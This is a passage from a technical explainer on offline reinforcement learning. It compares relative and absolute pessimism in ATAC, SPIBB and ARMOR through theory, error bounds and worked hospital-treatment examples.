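The critic now only has to distinguish the actor's actions from the recorded ones, by giving high values to the recorded actions and low values to the actor's. The actor does best by making its actions indistinguishable from the recorded ones. In the clinic, the critic can set one of f(A) and f(B) to 0 and the other to 1, whichever way lowers the actor's score. That score is then −|x|, and the best policy gives B to 20% of patients, as μ did.

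A generative adversarial network works the same way, with a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. If 𝓕 is rich enough to approximate every bounded function that has no abrupt jumps, the largest gap the critic can achieve is an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over all functions in a class. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) had already used this kind of objective for pure imitation. Its algorithm, AdVIL, trains a critic-like function against the policy and gives that function the higher learning rate, as ATAC does with its critic.

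With a less flexible critic class 𝓕, the actor doesn't have to copy μ exactly. It only has to be indistinguishable from μ under the functions in 𝓕. If realizability holds, this is enough for the actor to perform as well as μ, because 𝓕 contains the actor's true value function.

At λ = 0, the critic in the absolute version sets f to zero everywhere, so every policy scores zero and the choice between them is arbitrary. In the clinic, the problem appears before λ reaches zero. In the corresponding absolute game, the critic minimises f(s, π) + λ·𝓔 and the actor maximises f(s, π). At λ = 0.1, the critic can bring the score to zero for any policy that gives B to at least 4% of patients. The winning policy gives B to 2%, a tenth of what μ did, while relative pessimism at the same λ gives B to 21.6%.

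That contrast depends on the critic's values being unable to fall below zero. If f could take any value, both games would choose the same policy in the clinic for every positive λ, because the critic's best response would lower the two policies' scores by amounts that differ only by a constant. Value functions are bounded in practice, and the theory assumes these bounds, but the relative form's advantage here requires both the subtraction and the restrictions on the critic.

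The order of moves also matters. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline algorithm from 2020, trains its critic on a similar gap between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, but its critic moves first and the policy follows from it. Cheng and colleagues show that without the Bellman term, CQL's critic gives all actions in a state the same value, so the resulting policy is arbitrary. Their argument leaves out an extra regularisation term in CQL, and nobody runs CQL without the Bellman term. Still, the argument explains why a similar loss doesn't give the same guarantee.

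### Is it imitation plus Bellman regularisation?

The conference slides summarize this as "Offline RL + Relative Pessimism = IL + Bellman Regularization", where IL is imitation learning. The right-hand side describes ATAC as an adversarial imitation learner whose discriminator is penalized for distinguishing the actor's actions from those in the data in ways that the rewards contradict. As λ rises, the discriminator is pushed closer to a Bellman-consistent value function, and the actor can depart from the actions in the data where those values favour other actions.

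The clinic example fits the equation, since the actor's score, x − 3.125x²/λ, is the true gain minus a penalty for moving away from μ. With one state and an unrestricted critic, relative pessimism is therefore a form of behavior regularisation, the older approach of penalising a policy's distance from the data. The two approaches differ when the critic class restricts how values can vary between actions. If every critic in 𝓕 gives two brands of the same drug the same value, ATAC can switch all patients from one brand to the other without a penalty, because 𝓛 doesn't change. A KL penalty would still lower the policy's score, although the switch carries no risk.

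The equation fits small values of λ better than large ones. When λ is large, the game is close to ordinary value estimation and involves little imitation. Imitation also doesn't guarantee a good policy. If a mediocre policy collected the data, ATAC at λ = 0 produces a mediocre policy too.

### The theoretical algorithm

To solve the game, Cheng and colleagues start from a uniform policy and repeat two steps for K rounds. First, they choose the critic f_k that minimises 𝓛 + λ·𝓔 for the current policy π_k, with both terms estimated from the dataset. Then they update the actor with a no-regret procedure.

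A greedy actor would fail because the critic changes in response to the actor's latest policy. In the clinic with λ = 1, when the actor's policy is μ, the critic matches the true rewards, so a greedy actor gives everyone B. The critic then sets f(B) = 0 and f(A) = 0.5, and the actor moves everyone to A. This makes the critic rate B above A again, and the cycle repeats forever.

A no-regret actor takes smaller steps and learns from all the critics so far. Its regret against a fixed policy π is

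Σ over k of E_π[ f_k(s, π) − f_k(s, π_k) ],

the total by which π would have outscored the actor's successive policies, in the states that π visits. The procedure qualifies if this total grows more slowly than K for any π in the class and any sequence of critics, however hostile. PSPI's multiplicative update, which is mirror descent run separately in each state, meets the condition. Its average regret shrinks like √(log|𝓐|/K), where |𝓐| is the number of actions, so four times as many rounds halve it. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, replace log|𝓐| with the KL divergence from the comparison policy to the starting policy, which extends the result to continuous actions.

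In the clinic, these updates settle, on average, where the critic values A and B equally. With λ = 1, the resulting policy gives B to 52% of patients, compared with 36% in the formal game. The two differ because the actor's update treats the latest critic as fixed, while the leader in the formal game accounts for the critic's reaction. The algorithm is therefore slightly less conservative than the objective it is based on, though both policies beat μ.

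The algorithm outputs a mixture of the K policies. The agent picks one of them at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The theory bounds the average performance of the K policies, but not the performance of the last one.

Cheng and colleagues also break down how far the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy π. Apart from sampling error, the shortfall consists of the actor's regret and the difference between the critic's average Bellman error on μ's data and on π's. That difference is zero when π is μ, so the guarantee against μ holds even if the critic is poor. The guarantee against better policies requires a good critic and data that cover those policies.

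### The practical algorithm

The deep learning version replaces both steps with gradient updates on random batches of 256 records. The actor and two critics are separate neural networks.

The critics' learning rate is 0.0005, and the actor's is a thousandth of that. Because the actor changes so slowly, each critic can approach its best response, and the actor's small steps mimic a no-regret procedure. Cheng and colleagues chose the rates by running ATAC at λ = 0 on two datasets and keeping the pair of rates that led it to imitate the data most closely, which requires no interaction with the environment.

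After every update, the algorithm projects the critics' weights to keep each layer's norm at or below 100. Some bound is essential because doubling a critic's outputs f also doubles the gap 𝓛, so at λ = 0 an unconstrained critic could grow without limit. Cheng and colleagues found that penalising large weights instead was less reliable.

The Bellman error needed a new loss, which they call the double-Q residual algorithm (DQRA) loss. Let f̄ be the smaller of two slowly updated copies of the critics. The loss is

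(1 − w)·avg[ (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))² ] + w·avg[ (f(s, a) − r − γf̄(s′, π))² ].

The second term is the conventional one. It fits f to a target computed from older copies of the critics, using the smaller of their estimates to counteract overestimation. But the target keeps changing, and the estimates can diverge when π's actions are far from the data. Cheng and colleagues found that the error diverged with w = 1. The first term uses the current critic on both sides, which gives training a fixed objective. With w = 0, training was stable but produced poor policies. They used w = 0.5 throughout.

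The actor's loss uses only one of the two critics. Using the minimum of both, as some well-known algorithms do, made ATAC's training swing back and forth between the critics at small λ, which spoils the imitation behavior intended at λ = 0. The actor also has to keep a minimum amount of randomness so that it doesn't settle early on a poor policy. Training starts with 100 epochs of behavior cloning, which fits the actor to the recorded actions by supervised learning, followed by 900 epochs of the game.

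### Where practice leaves the theory

Several assumptions of the proofs don't hold for the practical algorithm. A gradient step doesn't find the worst critic, so the actor's score may not be a lower bound on its improvement. The DQRA loss leaves out the correction for noisy next states. In the earlier example with next states worth 0 and 10, training can reduce the first term of the loss by pulling those correct values together. The minimum-randomness rule can exclude μ from the policy class if μ is deterministic. The algorithm also returns its last policy or a saved one, whereas the theory requires the mixture.

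Jiang and Xie raise a further problem with the conventional Bellman updates. In a task with a fixed number of steps, these updates fit the last step first and freeze it before moving to earlier ones, so pessimism about the start state has little influence on the values of later states. This objection applies most directly to the absolute version. ATAC's term 𝓛 acts on the critic at every recorded state, though half of ATAC's Bellman loss still relies on lagging targets.

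The largest gap is in the actor. Adam, the optimiser that ATAC uses, has no no-regret guarantee for neural networks, and a better optimiser might not be enough. PSPI updates the policy separately in each state, but a network shares its parameters across states, so improving the policy in one state can make it worse in another. Li and colleagues call this contextual coupling. Suppose a policy with a single parameter p treats patients in group 1 correctly with probability p and patients in group 2 correctly with probability 1 − p, and half of the data come from each group. If 90% of the comparison policy's patients are in group 1, p should be 1, and if 90% are in group 2, p should be 0. The data and the critic are the same in both cases, so the learner must choose the same p, and its regret is at least 0.4 per round in one of them.

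Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any update that uses only statistics of the data distribution, as ATAC's gradient step does, has problems on which its average regret never falls below a constant, even with infinite data and exact critics. They avoid this result by adding an assumption about how well the critic's values match the directions in which changing its parameters can move the policy. One of the two updates they derive is closely related to behavior cloning when the data come from the comparison policy, which gives a second link between offline learning and imitation, this time through the actor.

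The coupling problem arises because the learner doesn't know how often the comparison policy visits each state. When that policy is μ, the learner can get these frequencies from the dataset, so the coupling problem doesn't prevent ATAC from matching μ. But it still weakens the claim that ATAC can compete with any policy the data cover.

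## What happens when the uncertainty set is too small or too large?

The guarantees so far assume that the uncertainty set contains the truth, which depends on the chosen radius. If the radius is too small, the set may exclude the truth. A policy's worst case over the set is then not a reliable guide to its real performance, and neither objective guarantees anything. If the radius is too large, the set contains the truth and the proofs still hold, but the set also contains hypotheses that the data make very unlikely, and one of these can determine which policy is chosen. When that happens, relative pessimism keeps the reference policy, while absolute pessimism can choose a worse one.

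### Three treatments at every radius

Suppose a hospital has records on three treatments. Half of the 100 patients who received the reference treatment recovered. Treatment b cured 6 of 10 patients, and treatment t cured 200 of 1,000. The uncertainty set gives each treatment its own interval of possible recovery rates,

observed rate ± c/√n,

where n is the number of patients and c is a number that acts as the radius. The interval stops at 0 and 1.

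Absolute pessimism picks the treatment whose interval has the highest lower bound. Relative pessimism switches from the reference only if an alternative's lower bound is above the reference's upper bound, because the adversary can set the two rates separately. Randomising doesn't help in this example.

| c | Absolute pessimism | Relative pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.24 | b | b |
| 0.24 to 0.46 | b | reference |
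| 0.46 to 4.39 | reference | reference |
| 4.39 to 6.32 | t | reference |
| above 6.32 | no preference | reference |

At c = 0.3, for example, the interval for b starts at 0.505 and the reference's runs from 0.47 to 0.53. The lower end for b is above the reference's lower end but below its upper end, so the two rules give different answers. At c = 5, the intervals for b and the reference both start at 0, while the interval for t starts at 0.04 because t has so many records. Absolute pessimism therefore selects t, the treatment with the worst results. When c is above 6.32, every interval starts at 0, and absolute pessimism provides no basis for choosing.

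If the observed rates are the true ones, the uncertainty set contains them at every c. For c between 0.24 and 0.46, absolute pessimism then gains 10 percentage points over the reference, a gain that relative pessimism forgoes. For c between 4.39 and 6.32, absolute pessimism does 30 points worse than the reference. Its guarantee still holds there, since t has the best worst case, but the guarantee doesn't protect patients from this loss.

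Suppose that b's true rate is 40%. A treatment that cures 40% of patients will cure at least six of ten about 17% of the time, so the hospital could easily have seen these records. The interval for b includes 40% only when c is at least 0.63. When c is below 0.24, both rules choose b and lose 10 points. Between 0.24 and 0.46, only absolute pessimism does. Between 0.46 and 0.63, the set still excludes the true rate, but both rules keep the reference, so the error does no harm. The records are identical whether b cures 40% or 60%, so the hospital can't tell from them which case it is in.

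Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can be from its true value, suggests setting c to about 1.55. All three intervals then contain their true rates with a probability of at least 95%, and both rules keep the reference. The values of c at which either rule picks b are much harder to justify. If b's true rate is 60%, an interval with c = 0.24 contains it only when exactly six of ten patients recover, which happens 25% of the time. An interval with c = 0.46 contains it 67% of the time.

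### Uncertainty about the reference

At c = 1.55, relative pessimism would not switch to b even if a million patients had received it and 60% had recovered, because the upper end of the reference's interval is 0.655 and more data on b would not lower it. To switch, the hospital would also need data from more than 240 patients on the reference treatment. Absolute pessimism would switch after 37 patients had received b, at the same observed recovery rate.

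Relative pessimism penalizes a new policy for uncertainty about the reference policy, but it also rules out a switch that might do harm. With 37 patients, b's true rate could be 35% while the reference policy's is 65%, and absolute pessimism allows the switch to b despite that risk.

This example is about as unfavourable to relative pessimism as possible, because the treatments share no uncertainty that the subtraction could cancel. The relative rule reduces to the check that compares a new policy's floor with the reference's ceiling. A single limit on the total misfit across the three treatments would suit relative pessimism better, because the adversary couldn't push every rate to its extreme at once. If each squared deviation is weighted in proportion to the number of patients and the total can't exceed c², relative pessimism chooses b up to c = 0.30 instead of 0.24. The absolute rule's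 choices stay the same.

### How a radius gets too large

A hospital would need to set c at nearly three times the reasonable value before absolute pessimism chose t. That would be careless with three treatments, but a large radius is easy to arrive at when the hypotheses are value functions. Xie and colleagues prove their main guarantee for a hard-edged set with a radius of

139·V²·log(|𝓕||Π|/δ)/N + 39·ε_𝓕.

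Here V is the largest possible value, N is the number of records, |𝓕| and |Π| are the numbers of critics and policies under consideration, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The last term, ε_𝓕, measures how badly the best critic in 𝓕 fits the truth.

With a million critics, a million policies and a failure probability of 5%, the logarithm is about 31. If the dataset has fewer than about 4,300 records, the radius then exceeds V², the largest possible squared Bellman error, so the set contains every critic and the data have no influence. By the same crude count, a neural network with a million 32-bit weights would need about three billion records. The constants come from the proof and are surely larger than necessary, but if a developer uses a smaller radius, the proof no longer guarantees that the set contains the true critic.

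The formula also requires ε_𝓕, which nobody knows in a real problem. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to model selection. The lower limit on the radius is simpler when the hypotheses are models of the world. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) prove that relative pessimism does no worse than the reference at any radius above a threshold that doesn't depend on the dataset's size.

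Excess pessimism also has a drawback that no comparison with the reference reveals. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value of those regions is high. For example, the hospital keeps its reference treatment at c = 1.55 and never learns whether b was better.

### ATAC's guarantee against μ with finite data

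In ATAC, a large data-fit weight λ corresponds to a small radius. Proposition 3 holds at any λ only because the true value function incurs no penalty when data is unlimited. In a finite dataset, noise gives even the true value function a nonzero estimated error.

Let d = log(|𝓕||Π|/δ), and scale the rewards so that the largest possible value is 1. The estimated error of the true value function is then at most of order d/N. Selecting the true function incurs a penalty of λ times that error, so the critic may instead select a false one that fits the noise better and overstates the actor's improvement. The actor's score can exceed its true improvement by about λd/N. Estimating 𝓛 from a sample adds an error of order √(d/N).

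Proposition 6 of Cheng and colleagues turns this into a bound. With high probability,

J(μ) − J(π̄) ≤ order of [ √(d/N) + λd/N ] / (1 − γ) + the actor's average regret against μ,

where π̄ is the mixture of policies that the algorithm outputs. The bound shrinks towards the regret term as long as λ grows more slowly than N. If λ is at most about √(N/d), the λ term is no larger than the sampling error, and the whole statistical shortfall falls like N^(−1/2).

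Microsoft's summary, that the learned policy is no worse than μ whatever the weight, is therefore an idealisation. The range of safe weights is very wide and is known in advance to start at zero, but it has an upper end, which the bound gives only up to constants.

Proposition 6 also assumes that the critic class contains the true value functions. Cheng and colleagues' more general version allows for a misfit ε_𝓕, which adds terms of order √ε_𝓕 and λ·ε_𝓕. If ε_𝓕 is 0.001 and λ is 1,000, the second term is 1, as large as the whole range of values. More data won't reduce this term, so an imperfect critic class limits how large λ can be.

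### The gap to better policies

A small λ protects the comparison with μ, but it makes the critic unreliable for anything else. The critic can lower 𝓛 by at most a constant amount, so its penalty never exceeds roughly that amount. Its average squared Bellman error is therefore at most of order 1/λ, apart from noise. The typical error can be about 0.1 at λ = 100, and as large as the values themselves at λ = 1.

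These errors cancel in the comparison with μ but not in the comparison with another policy π, where their effect depends on how well the data cover π. Cheng and colleagues measure coverage by C, the largest factor by which any critic's average squared Bellman error can grow from the data to the states and actions that π visits. C is never larger than the concentrability coefficient, and it may be much smaller if the critics can't distinguish the states and actions π visits from those in the data.

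For a policy with coverage C, the bound on the gap J(π) − J(π̄) contains a term of order √(C/λ) as well as λd/N. Raising λ shrinks √(C/λ) and increases λd/N, and the two balance when λ is of order (N/d)^(2/3). Theorem 5 uses that setting and gives a gap of order

√C · (d/N)^(1/3) / (1 − γ),

plus the actor's average regret against π. If the data cover only part of what π does, there is a further term for the critic's errors on the rest.

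The table shows both bounds for a million records, with d = 30 and C = 1. It leaves out constant factors, the regret, and the division by 1 − γ.

| λ | Shortfall against μ | Gap to a well-covered policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

These figures show how the bounds change with λ and aren't forecasts. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies them all by 100, and only the shortfalls at λ = 1 and λ = 100 stay below the maximum possible value of 1.

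Setting λ too large damages both guarantees, as setting the radius too small did in the hospital example. Setting λ too small damages only the guarantee relative to better policies. Robust policy improvement therefore protects against doing worse than existing practice over a wide range of λ values, but getting close to the best policy the data cover still takes tuning.

With λ tuned to order (N/d)^(2/3), the shortfall against μ falls only like N^(−1/3), whereas a smaller λ would give N^(−1/2). The best λ also depends on C. The two terms balance at a λ ten times higher for a policy with C = 1,000 than for one with C = 1, and the developer knows neither the best policy nor its coverage.

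### Rates for absolute and relative pessimism

At a well-chosen radius, absolute pessimism has similar guarantees. With the hard-constraint method of Xie and colleagues, the learned policy's shortfall against policies the data cover shrinks as N^(−1/2). This includes μ, the policy that collected the data, because the data always cover it. The rate is slower for PSPI, the penalised version.

| Method | Objective | Form | Rate for a covered policy | Extra data needed to halve the error |
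|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' exact search | Absolute | Hard boundary | N^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| PSPI | Absolute | Penalty | N^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| PSPI with linear critics | Absolute | Penalty | N^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| ATAC | Relative | Penalty | N^(−1/3), plus regret | 8 times |

The table shows a faster rate for relative pessimism than for PSPI because the two analyses treat the policy class and the regret differently. PSPI builds each policy from all the critics so far, so the number of policies it could produce grows exponentially with the number of rounds T. Its statistical error therefore grows like (T/N)^(1/3), while its average regret shrinks like T^(−1/2). Both are of order N^(−1/5) when T = N^(2/5). Theorem 5 instead assumes a policy class of fixed complexity, and its bound keeps the regret as a separate term. Cheng and colleagues say that with PSPI's policy class their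 rate would be the same as PSPI's. The difference also disappears with linear critics, because the complexity of the policies then barely depends on T.

The gap between N^(−1/2) and N^(−1/3) comes from the penalty. Cheng and colleagues report that their method would also reach N^(−1/2) with a hard constraint instead, but that version would be impractical to run, as is Xie and colleagues' exact search.

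All the rates in the table require both realizability and completeness, at least approximately. Proposition 6 needs only realizability and a policy class that contains μ. So the relative objective's advantage is in its comparison with μ, which holds even when λ is badly chosen and under a weaker assumption about the critics. It has no advantage in how fast it approaches the best covered policy.

### Why the data can't easily choose the setting

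In supervised learning, a developer tries several settings and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out data. Held-out data are less helpful here because they come from the same behavior policy as the training data, so they are sparse for the same states and actions. If the hospital holds out five of the ten patients who received b, those five are unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about b that remains after training on the other five.

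The learner's own scores aren't a way to choose c or λ either. In the hospital example, the best worst-case recovery rate is 60% at c = 0 and falls as c rises, so choosing the c with the highest score always means choosing no pessimism. ATAC's score likewise rises with λ. Choosing the critic that fits the data best also favors the largest λ, because a larger λ forces a better fit.

The alternative is to estimate each finished policy's value from the records, which is called off-policy evaluation. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested this on ten simulated control tasks in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each task they trained 256 policies with different settings, using behavior cloning, CRR and D4PG. CRR imitates the recorded actions but favours those that the critic rates highly, while D4PG maximises the critic's values with nothing to keep it near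 the data. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure how well it actually performed.

The critics from training overestimated the policies' values on every task. On the hardest tasks, which involve controlling a simulated humanoid from camera images, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated values but performed the worst. Training a fresh critic for each finished policy, a method called fitted Q-evaluation, reduced the overestimation considerably. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings was then above 0.9 on most tasks for behavior cloning and CRR, but it stayed low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks.

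Paine and colleagues conclude that offline selection is feasible, which seems fair for methods that stay close to the data. Their finding is less encouraging for choosing λ. None of their algorithms used an uncertainty set, but a small λ also keeps a policy close to the data, and a large one lets it move away. The estimates would then be most reliable at small λ, where ATAC's guarantee against μ already protects the developer, and least reliable at large λ, where that guarantee weakens.

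Fitted Q-evaluation also has settings, such as network size, and Paine and colleagues leave open how to choose them. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Importance sampling, which reweights recorded trajectories by how likely the new policy would be to produce them, avoids the extra network but needs enormous amounts of data. If a deterministic policy agrees with the recorded action half the time at each step, only about one trajectory in a million matches it for 20 steps.

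Zhang and Jiang's own method compares candidate value functions in pairs. For each pair, it groups the states and actions to which both candidates give nearly the same values. Within each group, it averages the reward plus the discounted next value, which removes much of the noise that makes Bellman errors hard to estimate. It scores each candidate by its largest error against these averages across all its pairings, then selects the candidate with the lowest score. It chooses how close two values must be to count as the same automatically, by trying several tolerances and keeping the one with the smallest error.

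On Atari games, this sometimes needed a twentieth as much data as selection by fitted Q-evaluation. It did worse in continuous control, where the critics from training were often poor estimates of any policy's value. To fix this, Zhang and Jiang fit new critics with several evaluation methods and use the tournament to choose among them. Pessimistic critics would probably need the same treatment, since training pushes them away from the most accurate estimate.

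Simpler heuristics exist, but they may perform worse. *RAMBO-RL* (2022), which trains a pessimistic model of the environment, selects settings offline based on low and stable value estimates. This favours more cautious settings than choosing the highest score would. Tuning in the real environment still gave better results. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers on offline reinforcement learning avoid the problem by reporting results at the best settings found. Cheng and colleagues also chose λ for each dataset by online evaluation.

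### When some online trials are possible

Many developers can run a few policies in the real world, provided none is much worse than current practice. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at λ = 0, where ATAC imitates the behavior policy μ, and raising λ until performance drops. Absolute pessimism has no comparable starting point, because the policy it selects at λ = 0 is arbitrary.

However, a single tenfold step in λ could go from a safe policy to a harmful one. In the table of bounds above, going from λ = 1,000 to 10,000 raises the possible shortfall against μ from 0.035 to 0.31. Each trial also needs enough patients to distinguish a real drop from noise. With recovery rates near 50%, reliably detecting a drop of five percentage points takes well over a thousand patients per policy.

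Online trials also change how much pessimism is desirable, because a trial provides information as well as a result. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) contrasts an offline learner, which ranks actions by their estimated reward minus a multiple of the uncertainty, with an online learner, which adds the multiple instead. At c = 1.55, the hospital's pessimistic choice is the reference and its optimistic choice is b. With 1,000 more patients coming, the hospital could try b on 100 of them. It would lose about 10 recoveries if b's true rate is 40%, but if the rate is 60%, it could keep using b and gain about 100. With only a handful of patients left, it would have little time to use what it learned.

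Recent work on this mixed setting includes *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) and *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers methods that learn a model of the environment.

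## Which policy can serve as the reference, and what does the choice cost?

ATAC measures improvement over the behavior policy μ, which is a convenient reference because the dataset contains μ's actions and therefore covers μ. But a developer may want a different reference. For example, a hospital might have ten years of records from varied practice but want to improve on a new written guideline that none of its doctors followed in those years. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *ARMOR*, call guaranteed improvement over μ "weak" policy improvement, and guaranteed improvement over any policy the developer names "strong" policy improvement.

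### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, the best-known method for the weak kind. The learner counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

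Suppose doctors treated 1,000 similar patients, giving 500 of them treatment A, 480 B, 15 C and 5 D. With a threshold of 20 patients, the new policy still gives C to 1.5% of patients and D to 0.5%, as the doctors did. The other 98% get whichever of A and B looks better. The policy won't use C more often than the doctors did, even if C cured all 15 patients who got it.

SPIBB uses no adversary and starts from the same requirement as Petrik and colleagues, that the new policy be no worse than the baseline under every plausible model, up to a tolerance ζ. It searches a smaller set of policies whose improvement it can assess, rather than searching for the best policy that meets this requirement. This makes it about as fast as ordinary planning, whereas optimizing the exact relative objective is NP-hard.

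Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues gives the tolerance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

4V/(1−γ) · √( (2/m) · log(2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ) ) − (the gain in the estimated model),

where m is the threshold, V is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Their first test was a five-by-five grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With m = 20, one of the values they tried, and δ = 0.05, the first term comes to about 128, although no return can exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. So the case for SPIBB at practical thresholds comes from experiments.

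Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average score both over all runs and over the worst 1%. In the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Planning in the estimated model beat the baseline on average but often produced very bad policies, because even large datasets contained some actions only once or twice. A variant of SPIBB that is also allowed to drop rarely seen actions has no safety guarantee, but it stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs.

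Absolute pessimism did worse than planning in the estimated model. Its policy stayed near the centre of the grid, where the data were densest and the possible model error smallest, instead of heading for the goal. Laroche and colleagues left the relative objective out of the comparison because the workaround of Petrik and colleagues treats the baseline's transitions as known. The baseline in this experiment had some chance of taking every action, so the workaround would have treated the whole estimated model as exact.

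A hard threshold treats 19 observations very differently from 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a budget. In each state, the policy may move away from the baseline as long as the changes in action probabilities, each multiplied by the model error for that action, total at most ε. If ε is 0.1 and the errors for actions A and B are both 0.1, the policy can move 50 percentage points from A to B. If the error for action C is 0.5, it can move only about 17 points from A to C.

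### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities, and hospitals rarely have a formula for what their doctors do. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the observed frequencies instead. Their Theorem 3.2 adds a term to the tolerance,

2R/(1−γ) · √( (3|S||A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

where R is the largest reward, δ′ controls the chance that the estimate is badly off, and N is the number of whole trajectories. In the grid, with δ′ = 0.05, this term is about 5 after 10,000 trajectories, so it's also far too loose to use as a forecast.

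No setting of the algorithm can shrink this term. Simão and colleagues explain that if it could vanish without data, a developer could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy.

One experiment measured how much estimating the baseline lowers performance, using a simulated helicopter that earns up to 10 for leaving its area near the top-right corner and −1 for flying too fast. The table shows the average score over 1,000 datasets of each size and the percentage of runs that scored above the true baseline's average.

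| Records | Baseline supplied | Baseline's own score | SPIBB | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | True | 2.27 | 2.85 (93%) | 2.99 (99%) |
| 3,000 | Neural network estimate | 1.47 | 2.29 (58%) | 2.48 (76%) |
| 10,000 | True | 2.27 | 3.34 (99%) | 3.54 (100%) |
| 10,000 | Neural network estimate | 1.88 | 2.97 (97%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |

With 3,000 records, the estimated baseline scored about a third lower than the true baseline, and SPIBB barely made up the loss. With 10,000, using the estimate mattered much less. Any method that takes an imitation of existing practice as its reference has this problem, because a policy can match the imitation and still do worse than the practice.

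Both guarantees also assume that the baseline collected the data. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on the grid with data from a random policy while keeping the old baseline as the reference. SPIBB still did better than the competing algorithms, but it wasn't completely safe when both the threshold and the dataset were small.

### A reference that the data never show

ARMOR (Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning) removes this assumption. The reference can be any policy in the class Π that the developer can query for an action in any state. The learner solves the relative objective, using models of the world as the hypotheses.

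The radius of the uncertainty set is again α, and the loss that measures a model's fit adds up, over all the records,

−log P_M(s′|s, a) + (R_M(s, a) − r)²/V²,

so a model does badly if it gives low probability to the transitions that occurred or if it predicts the wrong rewards.

ATAC compares π with μ by averaging over the recorded states and actions, which is possible only because μ produced them. ARMOR can simulate both π and the reference policy in each candidate model, so it can evaluate a reference that reaches states or takes actions missing from the data.

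Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The policy that collected the data always went left, while the reference policy always goes right. Because the data contain no information about the right side, the uncertainty set includes one model in which the right end gives a reward of 1 and another in which it gives none.

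| Policy | Value if the right end pays 1 | Value if it pays 0 | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Always right (reference) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under absolute pessimism, the learner goes left for a guaranteed reward of 0.1. Under relative pessimism, it goes right, because the adversary can respond to any move to the left by choosing the model in which the reference policy earns 1.

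The example makes relative pessimism look slightly better than it is, because the reference happens to be optimal and the learner has no evidence of that. If the right end gave no reward, the learner would have the same data, make the same choice, and give up the reward of 0.1 that the data show is available. The guarantee would still hold, because the learned policy would be no worse than the reference. The reference here adds the developer's judgement about what the data don't cover, so the outcome depends on how good that judgement is.

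### Why the safe radius doesn't grow with the data

Theorem 3 of Bhardwaj and colleagues states that if Π contains the reference and

α ≥ c·log(|𝓜₀|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref). Here 𝓜₀ is the full class of models before any data arrive, which must include the true one, and c is a fixed constant. The number of records doesn't appear.

The radius does not need to grow with the number of records, as a coin example shows. Suppose the coin is fair and a rival model puts the chance of heads at 60%. After one toss, the rival's likelihood divided by the true model's is 1.2 for heads or 0.8 for tails, which averages to 1. The average is still 1 after any number of tosses, for any rival. A positive quantity with an average of 1 has at most a one in 20 million chance of exceeding 20 million. With a million rivals, the chance that the ratio exceeds 20 million for any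 of them is therefore at most 5%. So a radius of log(20 million), about 16.8, keeps the true transitions in the set with at least 95% probability, whether there are a hundred records or a billion. The constant c allows for the rewards.

The set still shrinks as data accumulate. If a false model gives the typical record 10% less probability than the best-fitting model does, the set will exclude it after about 160 records.

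ARMOR's guarantee also has no error term, whereas ATAC's has one of order √(d/N). This is because ATAC estimates the comparison with μ from a sample, while ARMOR computes it exactly within each model. But ARMOR requires a model class that contains the true transitions and rewards, and its adversary has to find the worst model in that class. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is weak. In their benchmark tests, the learned policy usually matched or beat reference policies that chose actions outside the data.

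### The price of poor coverage

The guarantee against the reference ignores coverage, but the guarantee against better policies doesn't. Theorem 2 of Bhardwaj and colleagues sets α at c·log(|𝓜₀|/δ) and compares the learned policy with any other policy π† in Π. The gap J(π†) − J(π̂) is at most of order

( √C(π†) + √C(π_ref) ) · V/(1−γ) · √( log(|𝓜₀|/δ) / N ).

C(π) is the coverage measure from ATAC's bound, with model error in place of Bellman error. The reference policy has its own term, as in the bound of Petrik and colleagues.

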